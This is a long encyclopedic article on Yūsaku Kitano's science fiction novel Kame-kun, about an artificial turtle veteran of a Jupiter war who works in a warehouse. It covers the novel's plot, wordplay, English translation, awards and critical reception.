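# Kame-kun (Mr. Turtle), Yūsaku Kitano's novel about an artificial turtle

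## The book, its author and its story

*Kame-kun* (かめくん, 2001) is a science fiction novel by the Japanese writer Yūsaku Kitano. Its hero, Kame-kun, is a person-sized artificial turtle, one of a type that humans built to fight a war on Jupiter. He remembers almost nothing of the war. He rents a room, drives a forklift in a warehouse, borrows library books and wonders what he is. The book is known mainly for this character, a thinking machine built for combat whose concerns are mostly everyday ones. It won the Nihon SF Taisho, the annual grand prize of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, and Tyran Grillo's English translation appeared in 2016 as *Mr. Turtle*.

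### Kitano and his turtles

Kitano was born in 1962 in Hyōgo Prefecture in western Japan and made his debut in 1992 with *Mukashi, Kasei no atta basho* ("Where Mars Used to Be"). The book won the excellence prize (優秀賞) in the Japan Fantasy Novel Award, a competition for unpublished manuscripts, as noted in the record of *かめくん* at Japan's National Diet Library. This was the highest honour given that year, because the judges awarded no grand prize. The introduction to Kitano's *Flash Fiction From Around the World* (2017), a handful of very short stories in English, incorrectly lists the award as the grand prize.

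He has also written for performance. According to Japan Book Bank's entry for *Turtle Time*, in a catalogue for foreign publishers, he won the grand prize in a contest for new rakugo, comic storytelling in which one seated performer plays all the parts. His winning piece was titled "Geocentric Theory". In an interview with the critic Rachel Cordasco, Grillo, a translator and music critic, describes Kitano as a musician and performer and calls his prose musical too, though he concedes that he may be imagining the musicality.

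Kitano published *Crayfish Man* in 2001, the same year as *Kame-kun*. Its title recalls the "super crayfish", the turtles' enemy in the Jupiter war, and suggests that the two books are a pair, but it is less clear whether they share a setting. The book description that Grillo posted in ECM Reviews' *Latest translation published* mentions *Crayfish Man* only as another of Kitano's novels about nonhuman life, alongside *Fox Possession* (2011), and does not mention a shared setting.

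*Kameri* (カメリ), which Kawade Shobō Shinsha published in paperback in June 2016, is clearly linked to *Kame-kun*, since its heroine, Kameri, is the same kind of artificial turtle. According to the National Diet Library's record of the book, she works in a café in a world from which humans have vanished, alongside the owner and a colleague named Anne, who is a "Nutrian", a word formed from nutria, a large South American water rodent. The customers are *hitodenashi*, a common Japanese insult for a heartless brute that literally means "not a human". Kameri brings about small miracles to please them. In the chapter titles, she receives a ribbon, stands in a queue and wins a trip to Hawaii. Grillo, who calls the book *Kamélie*, told Cordasco that he hoped to translate it some day.

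Turtles kept appearing in Kitano's work after that, in much shorter stories. He posts a story of about a hundred Japanese characters on X (formerly Twitter) every day and has written more than 5,000 of them. *Turtle Time* (August 2024), the fourth book drawn from the series, collects 200 pieces and features many turtles. Grillo has translated some of the earlier stories into English. In one, the narrator hears a racket on the veranda and finds his turtle building things again, "by no small measure of skill". He begins to suspect that it is not a turtle, and his wife is astonished that he took so long to notice. In another, the narrator polishes his turtle before its hibernation with a turtle-shaped scrubbing brush, watches it shuffle over the carpet and thinks of a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner. Both stories joke about the difficulty of telling a turtle from a machine, which Kitano had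 already made the basis of a whole novel.

### Editions

*Kame-kun* first came out in 2001 in Tokuma Dual Bunko, a line of small-format paperbacks. Kawade Shobō Shinsha reissued it in August 2012 as a 292-page paperback in its Kawade Bunko series and released an e-book in February 2020.

Kurodahan Press, a small publisher in Fukuoka, released the English edition, the 172-page *Mr. Turtle*. Edward Lipsett, an American translator living in Japan, founded the press with two colleagues in 2002, and it published Japanese fiction in English until 2025, according to SF in Translation's *Interview with Edward Lipsett*. The National Diet Library's record of *Mr. Turtle* and the Texas A&M University Libraries' catalogue entry for it both date the edition to 2016, and at least one review had appeared by July of that year, though The Bedlam Files' review of *Mr Turtle* gives the date as 2017.

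When asked what makes translation from Japanese difficult, Lipsett first mentioned the everyday knowledge that authors share with readers at home but not with foreign readers. *Kame-kun* has many references that depend on such knowledge, including brand names and television characters. Grillo, though, found the puns, most of them on the word for turtle, harder than the cultural references.

### What the names mean

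*Kame* is the Japanese word for turtle, and *-kun* is a familiar form of address, most often for boys and younger men. The hero's name is therefore little more than the word for what he is. "Mr. Turtle" is just as plain but somewhat less warm, because "Mr." is more formal than *-kun*.

The word for Kame-kun's kind is a more elaborate joke. The summary of the 2012 paperback writes it in Chinese characters as 模造亀, "imitation turtle". The e-book's summary instead uses レプリカメ (*repurikame*), which joins *repurika*, the Japanese borrowing of "replica", and *kame*, "turtle", at their shared syllable *ka*. The library's record of *Kameri* gives 模造亀 as the spelling, followed by レプリカメ in brackets as the reading. Japanese writers often print a small pronunciation guide beside characters and give it a slightly different meaning. Here, the reader takes in the sober "imitation turtle" and the silly "replicaturtle"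 at once.

English has no such device, so Grillo used "replican(t)urtle", in which "replicant" and "turtle" overlap on the letter *t*, much as the Japanese words overlap on *ka*. The Japanese term contains only the neutral word "replica", whereas a replicant is one of the manufactured humans in the 1982 film *Blade Runner*. The added reference fits the book because Kitano's characters discuss *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, the Philip K. Dick novel on which the film is based. Grillo could not find a single English compound for a second blend, *kamemorii* (*kame* plus *memorii*, "memory"). He settled on "turtle recall", which sounds like *Total Recall*, the title of another film based on Dick's fiction.

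Japanese summaries describe Kame-kun as a thing that its makers modelled on a turtle. Writers in English, including the publisher, usually call him a cyborg, though strictly a cyborg is a living body with machine parts. Kame-kun knows from the start that he is not a real turtle, but he has more trouble working out what else he might be, because his shell both stores his experiences and learns from them.

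### Kame-kun's days

The novel opens with Kame-kun moving into Kurage-sō, which means something like "Jellyfish House" (*-sō* is a common ending for the names of modest apartment buildings). Like anyone new to a neighbourhood, he rents a room, tries to get a library card and goes to a job interview.

Kame-kun gets the job. M.A. Orthofer, reviewing *Mr. Turtle* (2016) in the Complete Review, describes him as mainly a forklift operator, on machines apparently adapted for turtles, which suggests that the employer has hired them before. The Japanese summary calls the warehouse work "special". According to Goodreads reviewers, containers arrive from Jupiter through a wormhole, a shortcut through space, and monstrous crayfish climb out of them. One reader quotes a line from the book that describes the job as "Robo-Turtle versus Super Crayfish". Kitano treats dealing with the crayfish as a regular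 duty, like stacking.

After work Kame-kun shops for his supper. One evening he buys cabbage, fried calamari and apples, then sits at home listening to "his beak tearing into each fleshy leaf" of the cabbage. Apples are his favourite, and both Japanese summaries mention his fondness for them and for the library. He visits the library often and looks over the shelf of new books before going to the desk.

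Kame-kun never speaks beyond a few grunts, but the third-person narration stays close to his thoughts. He owns a laptop, and one Goodreads reader adds that he walks upright and can communicate by typing because his hands are enough like a human's. His silence does not seem to isolate him, and Orthofer notes that he joins in what the people around him do more or less as anyone would. He does not drink with them, however, because he cannot hold his liquor.

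His closest human tie is to a woman named Miwako. When he first sees her, she is wearing a turtleneck sweater and a small backpack, and he thinks she looks exactly like a turtle. The joke is typical of how he looks at people. The Bedlam Files describes him as seeing the whole world in terms of shells and what lies inside and outside them. Miwako once worked on a research project whose members followed cats to record all their movements. Orthofer finds this hard to believe in a future where an electronic tag would do the job, but it suits the book's humour, in which people take immense trouble over animals and nobody remarks on it. A day out in the park, for instance, leads to a long conversation about nutria and otters.

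### The world around him

The novel is set in a near-future Japan that often feels like the Japan of 2001. Technology is more advanced, and other human-sized animals live among the people, but the characters refer to Pokémon and Thomas the Tank Engine. The most visible relic of larger events is the Tower of Progress, which was built during the war and is now an interactive museum.

Reviewers differ on how people treat Kame-kun. Orthofer says they recognise him as a turtle and mostly treat him normally. *Polar Bears and Cyborg Turtles*, Cordasco's essay for the 2017 Best Translated Book Award, gives a sadder account of a society that tolerates creatures like him but never accepts them, and where he cannot take public transport without schoolgirls mocking him. The publisher's description also refers to an "unsympathetic society". These accounts are compatible because the people who deal with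 Kame-kun regularly, at work or in the library, have got used to him, while the cruelty Cordasco describes comes from strangers.

Turtle shells have come into fashion, and people, especially teenage girls, wear imitation ones as accessories. Kame-kun, an imitation turtle with a human routine, therefore lives among humans dressed as turtles. The Bedlam Files complain that this idea leads nowhere in the plot, but it hardly needs to, because it works as part of the setting. It adds irony when schoolgirls laugh at Kame-kun on a train, since girls their age buy shells that look like his.

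### The war on Jupiter

Kitano explains little about the war. Humans built robot turtles and sent them to Jupiter to fight the super crayfish in their place. None of the reviewers who mention the war explains what the two sides were fighting over, and Orthofer finds the information about it vague throughout.

The novel leaves it unclear whether the war on Jupiter is over. People speak of it as past, and the Tower of Progress has already become a museum, but crayfish keep coming out of the containers. Kame-kun, who has to face them as part of his job, starts to wonder whether the fighting ever stopped. Orthofer also leaves the question open, writing "There was -- or is -- a war on Jupiter". The Japanese summary of the e-book ends its list of Kame-kun's likes and his new job with 木星では戦争があるらしい, "there is apparently a war on Jupiter", where *rashii* marks something that the speaker has only heard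 about or inferred. Kame-kun, too, hears about the war second-hand, although he may once have been a soldier on Jupiter.

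## How Kame-kun's mind works

Kame-kun has only the mind his makers gave him to find out what happened on Jupiter, and most of that mind is in his shell. Kitano explains how the shell works in reflective passages. Reviewers quote two of these passages at length, and the two agree closely.

### The learning shell

In the passage that Orthofer quotes, the shell collects experiences, stores them as memories and uses them to build a model of the world inside itself. A world model is an inner picture of how things are and how they behave, which its owner can consult before acting. New experience keeps overwriting and extending Kame-kun's model through a "feedback loop with the environment". When he does something, his surroundings respond, and the response changes the model that guides his next action.

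According to the longer passage in Cordasco's essay, Kame-kun both draws inferences from the model and perceives through it, so what he notices today depends partly on what he learned before. His shell routinely revises its contents, so a newer version of the world may erase an older one. One Goodreads reader compares the turtles' shells to hard drives full of information and memories, but a hard drive draws no inferences from its files and keeps them unchanged until someone deletes them.

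His job shows how this might work in practice. People have told him that the war is over, and a model that includes this should predict that the super crayfish will stop coming. But after he deals with the crayfish in one container from Jupiter, the next container to reach the warehouse has crayfish too. In lines that a Goodreads reader quotes, Kame-kun reflects that this combat never ends and wonders whether the war is still going on. Kitano gives only the observation and the doubt, so the prediction is a reconstruction. Still, the episode has every part of the loop: a belief he got from others, an action, a result that fits the belief badly, and a cautious revision, since he does not decide that people have lied to him.

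Other people's talk does little to help him. In another exchange from the same reader's review, a worker tells a character named Haru to think of a task as "combat in the broadest sense" and explains that he belongs to the anime generation. A human listener would take this as banter, but it is unreliable evidence for someone trying to work out whether there is a war on.

### Inside and outside

When Kame-kun sees a turtle in Miwako, he is interpreting her ordinary clothes in terms of the kind of body he knows best. In the passage that Cordasco quotes, he also thinks of himself as a shell and its contents. A turtle of his type looks at the outside from within its shell and forms its model there, so its perception is at least a kind of copy. Tyran Grillo's translation uses the word "facsimile", which also fits Kame-kun as an imitation turtle. Kame-kun concludes that the turtle can never leave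 its shell. Philosophers call a similar position indirect realism, the view that we perceive things only through inner representations of them. The standard worry about this view is that nobody can step outside their representations to compare them with the original. A living turtle cannot leave its shell either, because the shell has grown together with its ribs and backbone, and Kitano uses this anatomical fact to represent a limit on knowledge.

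Kame-kun also pictures a giant shell that contains the whole world, and inside his own shell a second world, where another self wears a shell that holds a third world. The inward half of this series follows fairly naturally from the idea of a world model. A model that guides a turtle's actions has to include the turtle and its shell, and a complete model of the shell would contain a further model. The outward half does not follow, because having a model of the world is no reason to think the world is inside someone else's model. Kame-kun nevertheless accepts both halves as something he already knew. Cordasco mentions that the plot depends on an idea about the nature of reality and how we perceive it, which she does not reveal, so the giant shell may be more than a metaphor.

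All this makes it hard to say where Kame-kun begins and ends. If he is everything inside his shell, then he includes the library and Miwako as he knows them, because he can reach them only through his model. The model also contains his picture of himself, so he is also one of the things represented inside the shell.

In an announcement in ECM Reviews, the translator asks what a cyborg turtle should do "when his shell is torn in two". Besides badly wounding Kame-kun, this would divide his memory and his picture of the world, and it would be unclear which half, if either, was still him. Neither Orthofer nor The Bedlam Files describes such an event. The phrase could refer to a scene they chose not to reveal, or it could be a metaphor for his being caught between his present life and a past on Jupiter.

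For Cordasco, the shell stands for a loneliness that no creature can overcome, and she asks whether humans too are stuck in their own brains. (In *Fuzzy Traumas*, a study of animals in Japanese literature, Grillo (2024) returned to the image, or at least to the pun, with a chapter called "Shell is other people", after Sartre's "Hell is other people".) Cordasco also notes that Kame-kun realises these reflections come to him because of how his makers designed him. This does not refute him, since a built-in belief can still be true, but he would find the belief convincing whether or not it was true, and he has no second mind with which to check it.

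### A mind without a voice

Kame-kun does not speak, so he gives no account of any of this himself. The people around him can judge only by his conduct, such as doing his job, choosing library books and keeping them company. He can also type, so he has some language, though the reviewers quote nothing he writes. A sufficiently good machine with no inner life could presumably do all these things, and nobody in the story can look inside him to check whether he has one.

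The narrator reports Kame-kun's thoughts and feelings. Kame-kun wonders about the war, and he eats his cabbage "enjoying the sounds" that it makes. In most fiction, statements like these would be enough to establish that a character is conscious. Readers do not ask for proof that Emma Woodhouse has feelings when Jane Austen has described them. By that convention Kame-kun is conscious, since the narrator repeatedly describes the small things that please and puzzle him.

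There is some reason to be careful about attributing feelings to Kame-kun. Close third-person narration mixes a character's thoughts with the narrator's wording, and readers usually separate the two by how the character talks. Because Kame-kun never talks, readers cannot tell how far "enjoying" is his own experience and how far it is the narrator's polite way of describing a machine, much as people say that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen. The passage about the world model adds to the doubt, because everything in it (processing, updating, inference) could happen without feeling. Orthofer does not choose between calling him a sentient being and a thinking machine.

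Kame-kun's enjoyment of cabbage is better evidence than his philosophizing that his mind exceeds what his job requires, because a warehouse robot needs to make inferences but has no obvious use for a pleasant crunch. A Goodreads reader asks whether his enjoyment of food shows a degree of enlightenment that should be impossible for a turtle of his type. That question assumes a limit on replica turtles that does not appear in the passages reviewers quote. Kame-kun supposes that his deepest thoughts are part of his design, and his taste for apples might be too.

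Kame-kun is silent, and a narrator tells his story. Cordasco compares the novel with Yoko Tawada's *Memoirs of a Polar Bear*, in which three generations of bears narrate their own lives, one of them sharing her part with her human trainer. Tawada's bears also think about writing, which they describe in terms of circus tricks and hunting. If Kame-kun told his own story, readers would have reason to doubt his feelings, since a manufacturer can build a machine to say that it has them. Instead, readers have to decide whether to believe the narrator, whom most are more inclined to trust. The reader knows Kame-kun far better than his friends do, and Cordasco finds that his silence makes the book lonelier.

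### The Tower of Progress and the missing past

The learning shell should contain Kame-kun's whole history, but much of it is missing. According to the summary of the 2012 paperback in the National Diet Library's record, he remembers the war on Jupiter least. One Goodreads reader writes that somebody erased his memories, while another writes that they fade from day to day and wonders about post-traumatic stress. A shell that overwrites itself could explain gradual fading, but not why the war in particular is gone.

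Kame-kun gets flashes of memory that he cannot place, and he suspects that someone has tampered with his mind for sinister purposes. Cordasco treats the tampering as a fact of the plot and calls the real reason for it ingenious, which implies that Kame-kun is right about the interference but may be wrong about the motive. Erasure is therefore the best-supported explanation.

According to The Bedlam Files, the Tower of Progress, the wartime building turned museum, first reminds Kame-kun of Jupiter. The review treats what returns as real memories of his own time there. That is the natural reading, and it suggests that whoever cleared his memory missed something, which the sight of the Tower brought back. But the museum may also have given him new memories, since his shell turns experiences into memories. If the exhibits deal with the war, he could come away with impressions of Jupiter that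 any visitor might have, and he would have trouble telling them from a veteran's memories. The review does not raise this possibility, and it remains a guess.

The English version encourages such doubts. Grillo told Cordasco that "turtle recall" kept the science-fiction feel of Kitano's pun. The phrase echoes the film *Total Recall*, in which a man goes to buy false memories of a trip to Mars and learns that he may have a real past there that somebody wiped from his memory. The film never quite confirms whether what he is living through is real or implanted. Kame-kun's situation with Jupiter is similar, but Grillo added the allusion to the film in translation.

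As Kame-kun prepares to hibernate, dreams begin to interrupt the story. The Bedlam Files calls the book increasingly hallucinatory from this point. A Goodreads reader who admired it describes a very gradual shift from simple life on earth to interplanetary war, and admits that even at the end he could not tell memory, present events and visions of the future apart. The way the shell works may explain this confusion. Kame-kun corrects his model against what he sees and touches while awake, but during hibernation he would have nothing to correct it against, and it would keep running much as a dream does. Remembered and invented scenes would then come to him in the same form, since the shell produces both.

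The Bedlam Files' reviewer suspects that some of the vagueness may come from the translation. But Grillo, the translator, told Cordasco in an interview that the novel's structure and wordplay are unusual for reasons readers should discover for themselves, which suggests that Kitano tied the strange language to the secret of the plot. Grillo also stayed in contact with Kitano throughout the translation, and Kitano cleared up points that confused him. Some effects have surely suffered in English, but the uncertainty looks deliberate.

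### "Why am I a turtle?"

Kame-kun might learn what he has done from memories of Jupiter, but they would not answer the question that Orthofer puts at the centre of the book, "Why am I a turtle?" Kame-kun may want to know why engineers who needed a soldier gave it the form of a turtle. He may also be asking what makes him a turtle, given that he knows he is only a likeness of one. On this second point, Orthofer remarks that the definition of Kame-kun's kind is as much of a problem as the question itself.

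Kame-kun has a turtle's beak and hibernates as turtles do, but everything he has learned since moving into his flat comes from people, including employers, librarians and Miwako. As Orthofer observes, this education makes him neither more of a machine nor more of a turtle, and he does not fit into the human world. His shell can model only what he encounters. Because he spends his days among humans, he learns to live as they do, though he will never quite manage it.

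Kame-kun turns to books. In one scene he looks for Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* at the library, finds that it is out on loan, and takes a book about the making of *Blade Runner* instead. The scene is a joke about copies, in which an imitation turtle wants a story about imitation people and gets an account of how it was filmed. The substitute may suit him well, since he, like the film, is something that people designed and built.

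Dick's novel resembles Kame-kun's own situation. Its androids look so human that bounty hunters have to identify them with an empathy test, and its humans keep electric animals because real ones have become rare and expensive. Kame-kun is both an android and an electric animal. But much of Dick's suspense comes from characters who may not know what they are, whereas Kame-kun knows he is artificial and is uncertain about what follows from that. Near the start of *Blade Runner*, an examiner tests a suspected replicant by asking him to imagine a tortoise lying on its back in the desert and explain why he isn't helping it. None of the reviewers mentions this connection, and Kitano may or may not have had it in mind when he chose Kame-kun's reading.

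The Bedlam Files reports that characters discuss Dick's novel at some length, "presumably" as a parallel to Kame-kun's dilemma. The same review mentions references to *Pinocchio* but doesn't explain how Kitano uses them. Carlo Collodi's puppet wants to become a real boy and finally does. It is not clear what becoming real would mean for Kame-kun, since his makers copied a turtle and his habits are copied from humans. Nothing in the reviewers' accounts suggests that he hopes to become a real turtle or a human.

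A Goodreads reader relays another possible answer, a warning against looking for deeper meaning because "Kame-kun is Kame-kun, and nothing but Kame-kun". The reader takes this to mean that Kitano refuses to let the turtle stand for something else. If Kame-kun is simply himself, he also need not be a proper example of any kind of thing, so the question no longer arises.

### Hibernation and the ending

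Orthofer writes that Kame-kun will, it seems, embrace his identity as a turtle and his destiny, without being sure where this leads. If so, he accepts the word "turtle" before he knows what it means for him. At the end of the novel, he stays as he is and prepares for winter, unlike Pinocchio, whose nature changes at the end of his story.

Kame-kun stores food for when hibernation is over, but according to a Goodreads reader he acknowledges that other turtles will enjoy it and he will not. The reader takes this as a hint that his last days are near. That is reasonable, though Orthofer's mention of a destiny leaves room for other readings, including a return to Jupiter. The overwriting shell allows a stranger reading, in which his body wakes in spring but the Kame-kun who stored the food is no longer in it. No reviewer proposes this, and the remark about other turtles counts against it.

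Kame-kun leaves the food where the other turtles will find it. Cordasco and Orthofer disagree somewhat about how much the novel has explained by the end. Cordasco is satisfied that there is a reason for the interference with Kame-kun's mind, while Orthofer still finds the events on Jupiter and the turtles' part in them mysterious. Both can be right, since a reader could learn why somebody altered Kame-kun's memory without learning what the war was about.

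## How the novel was received in Japan and in English

### The 22nd Nihon SF Taisho

*Kame-kun* won the 22nd Nihon SF Taisho in 2001, the year it came out. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, a professional association, has awarded the prize since 1980, and films, animation and manga can win it as well as novels. Katsuhiro Ōtomo's manga *Dōmu* won in 1983, and the television series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* shared the prize in 1997. The 1996 winner, the film *Gamera 2*, also has a turtle as its hero, a giant one that defends Japan against insect-like invaders from space.

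The description of *Mr. Turtle* on ECM Reviews calls the Taisho "Japan's Nebula", after the annual award of the American science fiction writers' association. Writers' associations give both awards, but members vote on the Nebulas, while a small jury picks the Taisho. The news site File 770, in *45th Japan SF Grand Prize*, lists five judges for the award announced in February 2025. A jury prize is good evidence that a few well-read specialists admired *Kame-kun*, but no evidence of how many ordinary readers did or of what the specialists admired in it.

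Fans gave the 2002 Seiun Award for best Japanese novel to Hōsuke Nojiri's *Fuwafuwa no Izumi* ("The Fountains of Fluffy"), another novel from 2001, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Seiun Award*. Nojiri's heroine is a schoolgirl who accidentally makes a substance lighter than air and harder than diamond, and much of the story is about what people can do with it. Kitano shows far less interest in how his inventions work. One year's results cannot show whether fans preferred engineering and the judges preferred puzzles.

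*Kame-kun* may have competed for the Taisho with Hikaru Okuizumi's *Chōruigakusha no fantajia* ("An Ornithologist's Fantasia"). Author Wars, an online database of book awards, lists Okuizumi's novel as a nominee but gives no year. Shūeisha published it in 2001, so the two books could well have competed. If they did, a small-format genre paperback beat a 496-page hardcover by a winner of the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's best-known award for new literary writers. But the database entry is weak evidence, because it also classes Okuizumi's novel as non-fiction.

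Kawade Shobō Shinsha reissued the novel in 2012, which suggests that it still had readers after eleven years, or at least that Kawade expected to find some. Kawade later published *Kameri* too.

### Reviews in English

Grillo announced his translation in mid-July 2016, and the Complete Review covered it ten days later. M.A. Orthofer gave the novel a B and called it "playful science fiction with effective serious and sinister undertones". He liked that it uses an animal where most fiction about artificial intelligence would use an ordinary machine, and he thought that Kame-kun's routine contrasted well with the stranger technology around him. His main reservation was that Kitano "perhaps ultimately offers too much mystery and too few answers", though he counted the uncertainty about Jupiter among the book's strengths.

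Cameron Allan McKean, who reviewed the book for *The Japan Times* that November, seems to have enjoyed what Orthofer found excessive. The Complete Review quotes him as saying that Kitano "loves layers" and that few stories about artificial intelligence are "as deceptively simple". If he is right, Kitano deliberately tells a plain story about a turtle with a job and a library card, and leaves readers to discover its complexity for themselves.

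This defence covers only part of Orthofer's complaint. Kame-kun cannot remember enough of the war to explain it, but Kitano could easily have included a character who did, such as a talkative guide at the Tower of Progress, and chose not to. Readers who reach the end without learning what the war was about can fairly complain. They have less reason to complain that Kame-kun never learns what makes him a turtle, because no guide could answer that question for him.

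The Bedlam Files is harsher. Its undated review refers to "the late Kurodahan Press", so it probably appeared after the press stopped publishing in 2025, more than twenty years after the novel. The reviewer calls Kame-kun's future "shockingly bland" and complains that the references to Pokémon and Thomas the Tank Engine belong to the early 2000s, though they were current for Kitano's first readers. Orthofer also noticed in 2016 that this future looked much like his own time, but he enjoyed the contrast between the ordinary and the odd. The Bedlam Files reviewer still has a point about how the book has aged, because readers in the 2020s find a future full of things from the recent past.

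The same reviewer thinks that two older novels did more with the idea of a nonhuman mind adapting to human life, and admits that knowing them may have made *Mr. Turtle* less enjoyable. One is Walter Tevis's *The Man Who Fell to Earth* (1963). The comparison is broadly fair, since Tevis's hero, Thomas Newton, is a very lonely alien living among humans. But Newton passes for human, makes a fortune and has a secret mission to save his people, and the novel is a tragedy because he fails. Kame-kun is obviously a turtle, works in a warehouse and has no mission that he can remember. His story can therefore be about the everyday details of settling in, which get little of Newton's attention because he is busy and rich.

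The other novel, Robert Silverberg's *Dying Inside* (1972), is a stranger choice. Its hero, David Selig, is a human New Yorker who is losing his ability to read minds. He and Kame-kun are isolated for nearly opposite reasons, since Selig has spent his life reading other people's thoughts and Kame-kun believes he can never leave his own shell.

Despite these objections, the review praises the "wildly surreal pull" of the late dream passages and recommends the novel as easy to read and "certainly unique", though neither streamlined nor cohesive. That last complaint is harder to answer than the one about precedents, because a reader may accept an admirer's explanation of why the dreams and the war interrupt the quiet story and still think the parts fit together clumsily.

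### The award that was an essay

Rachel Cordasco gave the book its warmest praise in English. Her interview with the translator had appeared by August 2016 (Grillo, 2016, *Interview with Yours Truly*). She later wrote an essay as a judge for the Best Translated Book Award, an American prize, in which she called *Mr. Turtle* and Yoko Tawada's *Memoirs of a Polar Bear* "masterpieces of narrative perspective".

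Grillo later overstated this in a blog post. In *Recognition of Mr. Turtle*, on ECM Reviews, he writes that the novel has gained recognition from *The Japan Times* and "a Best Translated Book Award", which readers could easily take to mean that it had won. It did not win, and the 2017 fiction prize went to *Chronicle of the Murdered House*, a Brazilian novel by Lúcio Cardoso. Grillo almost certainly meant Cordasco's essay, which appeared in a weekly series of posts by the judges. Her praise is worth having, but it was one judge's opinion, not the jury's decision.

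Cordasco says her interest in such books began with a paper she wrote in graduate school on the cat in James Joyce's *Ulysses*. That work led her to theories of animal consciousness, including William James's, and convinced her that people should try to see the world from another creature's perspective even though they can never truly know its mind. She credits Tawada and Kitano with doing more than putting human feelings into nonhuman bodies. But she also says that stories about other creatures are "still stories about ourselves", and she asks whether careless attitudes to animals reflect how people see foreigners or those with different abilities.

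These claims are hard to reconcile. If Kame-kun mainly represents the human outsider, his shell and beak are superficial features of a human character, and Kitano has done roughly what Cordasco says he avoided. She could reply that readers learn something about outsiders only by taking the turtle seriously as a turtle. The passage on the shell supports her, because in it Kame-kun reasons from the kind of body he has.

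### The difficulties of the translation

The Bedlam Files reviewer suspects that the English translation made the book uneven, and notes that Grillo's introduction describes the job as arduous. The suspicion is reasonable, since the passage on the shell that Cordasco quotes has phrases such as "making inferences through its management thereof", which would be hard to read in any novel. But Kitano may have written it that way, since a machine's reflections on its own processing could well sound like a technical manual. Only a comparison with the Japanese text could settle this, and the reviewer does not make one. Orthofer has no complaints about the English.

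Grillo took up a research post at Columbia University in 2017. In the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Welcomes Tyran Grillo, the 2017-18 Dorothy Borg Postdoctoral Scholar*, he says his biggest challenge in translation is usually cultural substitution, which means replacing a popular reference or idiom with an equivalent when it would make no sense to anyone who had not grown up in Japan. In *Mr. Turtle*, however, the puns gave him more trouble.

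Grillo's practice is relevant to the complaint about dated references. He would have had no reason to replace Pokémon and Thomas, which are familiar in both countries, but he may have changed other references, and readers of the translation cannot tell which. If he replaced obscure names with well-known ones, *Mr. Turtle* may feel more familiar, and perhaps blander, than *Kame-kun* does to a Japanese reader.

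Grillo told the institute that none of his translations is perfect and that his mistakes remind him how much he has to learn. He also called translation the deepest form of reading he knows and said it leaves him feeling that he understands a novel inside and out. By then he was already writing about *Mr. Turtle* as a scholar.

### *Fuzzy Traumas*

Grillo received his doctorate in Japanese literature from Cornell University in 2017 with the dissertation "Cats, Dogs, and Cyborgs: Transcending the Human-Animal Divide in Contemporary Japanese Literature". Later that year he was polishing an article on *Mr. Turtle*. This research led to *Fuzzy Traumas*, which Cornell University Press published in 2024. Grillo (2024) described the book on his blog as a testament to the work behind his doctorate.

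The background to both the dissertation and the book is Japan's "pet boom". According to the Weatherhead East Asian Institute interview, sociologists usually place its start in the early 2000s, when pet cats and dogs came to outnumber children, and connect it with worries about low birth rates and an ageing population, while Grillo places it in the mid-1990s, when books about pets began to flood the Japanese market. He also draws on the feminist scholar Chizuko Ueno, who studied how ideas of the family broadened in the late twentieth century to include less traditional households. On this account, pets could become family members because people had already become more flexible about who counted as family.

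*Kame-kun* came out during the pet boom, but its hero doesn't fit easily into a study of companion animals because he has no owner and pays his own rent. He could even be the opposite of a boom-era pet, an animal (or something like one) that people allow into the workplace and the library but don't take into the family. Grillo treats each work in *Fuzzy Traumas* as an example of a human-animal relationship gone wrong, and that description would certainly fit a turtle that humans built to fight for them.

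The book mainly defends anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human qualities to things that are not human. Critics say it hides what animals are really like. For example, someone who mistakes a frightened dog's bared teeth for a smile may hurt the dog or get bitten. Grillo accepts that anthropomorphism is an error but calls it a "productive" one, because it can make people reconsider what they mean by "human" and "animal". He thinks it breaks through human self-regard, while critics think it only protects that self-regard. He told the institute that he uses "productive error" to stress the need for "intellectual emergencies" that bring about change.

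Grillo's own example of guide dogs shows the limits of this idea. He says that many Japanese books about guide dogs were popular but led to very little new policy or infrastructure for blind people. He argues that such books often use animals to uphold an idealised picture of humanity. The error in this case produced sympathy and sales, so he still needs a way to tell in advance which errors will be productive.

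*Kame-kun* suits the theory better. When Kame-kun decides that Miwako looks exactly like a turtle, he makes the anthropomorphic mistake in reverse, and human readers see what it is like to have it made about them. The usual objection to anthropomorphism is also weaker in his case. Human descriptions may distort a real turtle's life, but people designed Kame-kun's mind and may have given it human qualities on purpose, so describing him in human terms might not be a mistake.

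Grillo almost certainly discusses the novel in detail in the fourth chapter, *Shell Is Other People*, which is about 26 pages long. The pun in the title fits Kitano's turtle hero, and Grillo had the article on *Mr. Turtle* in hand several years earlier. The abstract of Grillo's book lists its subjects as euthanasia, guide dogs, the supernatural, disability and, last, "cyborg Marxism". The list seems to follow the order of the chapters, so "cyborg Marxism" most likely refers to this one.

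The novel lends itself to a Marxist reading. Karl Marx argued that industrial workers become estranged from what they make, the activity of making it, one another and their own human nature. Kame-kun is worse off because he is himself a manufactured product. His makers meant him for their war, his employer has him moving other people's goods, and "Why am I a turtle?" is close to a question about his own nature. The word "cyborg" also recalls the American theorist Donna Haraway, whose "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) is a founding text for this kind of criticism. She called cyborgs the illegitimate offspring of militarism and capitalism, and added that such offspring are often unfaithful to their origins. Kame-kun, a weapon who would rather read library books, fits her description well, whether or not Grillo makes the comparison.

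The description on ECM Reviews offers some evidence against reading Kame-kun as an exploited worker. It lists his blue-collar job among the simple pleasures he wants to enjoy, along with the library and his laptop, whereas Marx's estranged worker feels at home only when he is not working. A Marxist could answer that a manufacturer able to design a worker's mind could also design it to like the work, which would make Kame-kun's contentment more troubling.

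Grillo is both the novel's translator and one of its critics. Few people can know the book as closely as its translator, but he also has a stake in its reputation, and his posts call it a masterpiece. His English also added the echo of *Blade Runner*, so critics whose reading depends on Kame-kun being a cyborg need to show that the idea is in Kitano's novel as well as in its English presentation.
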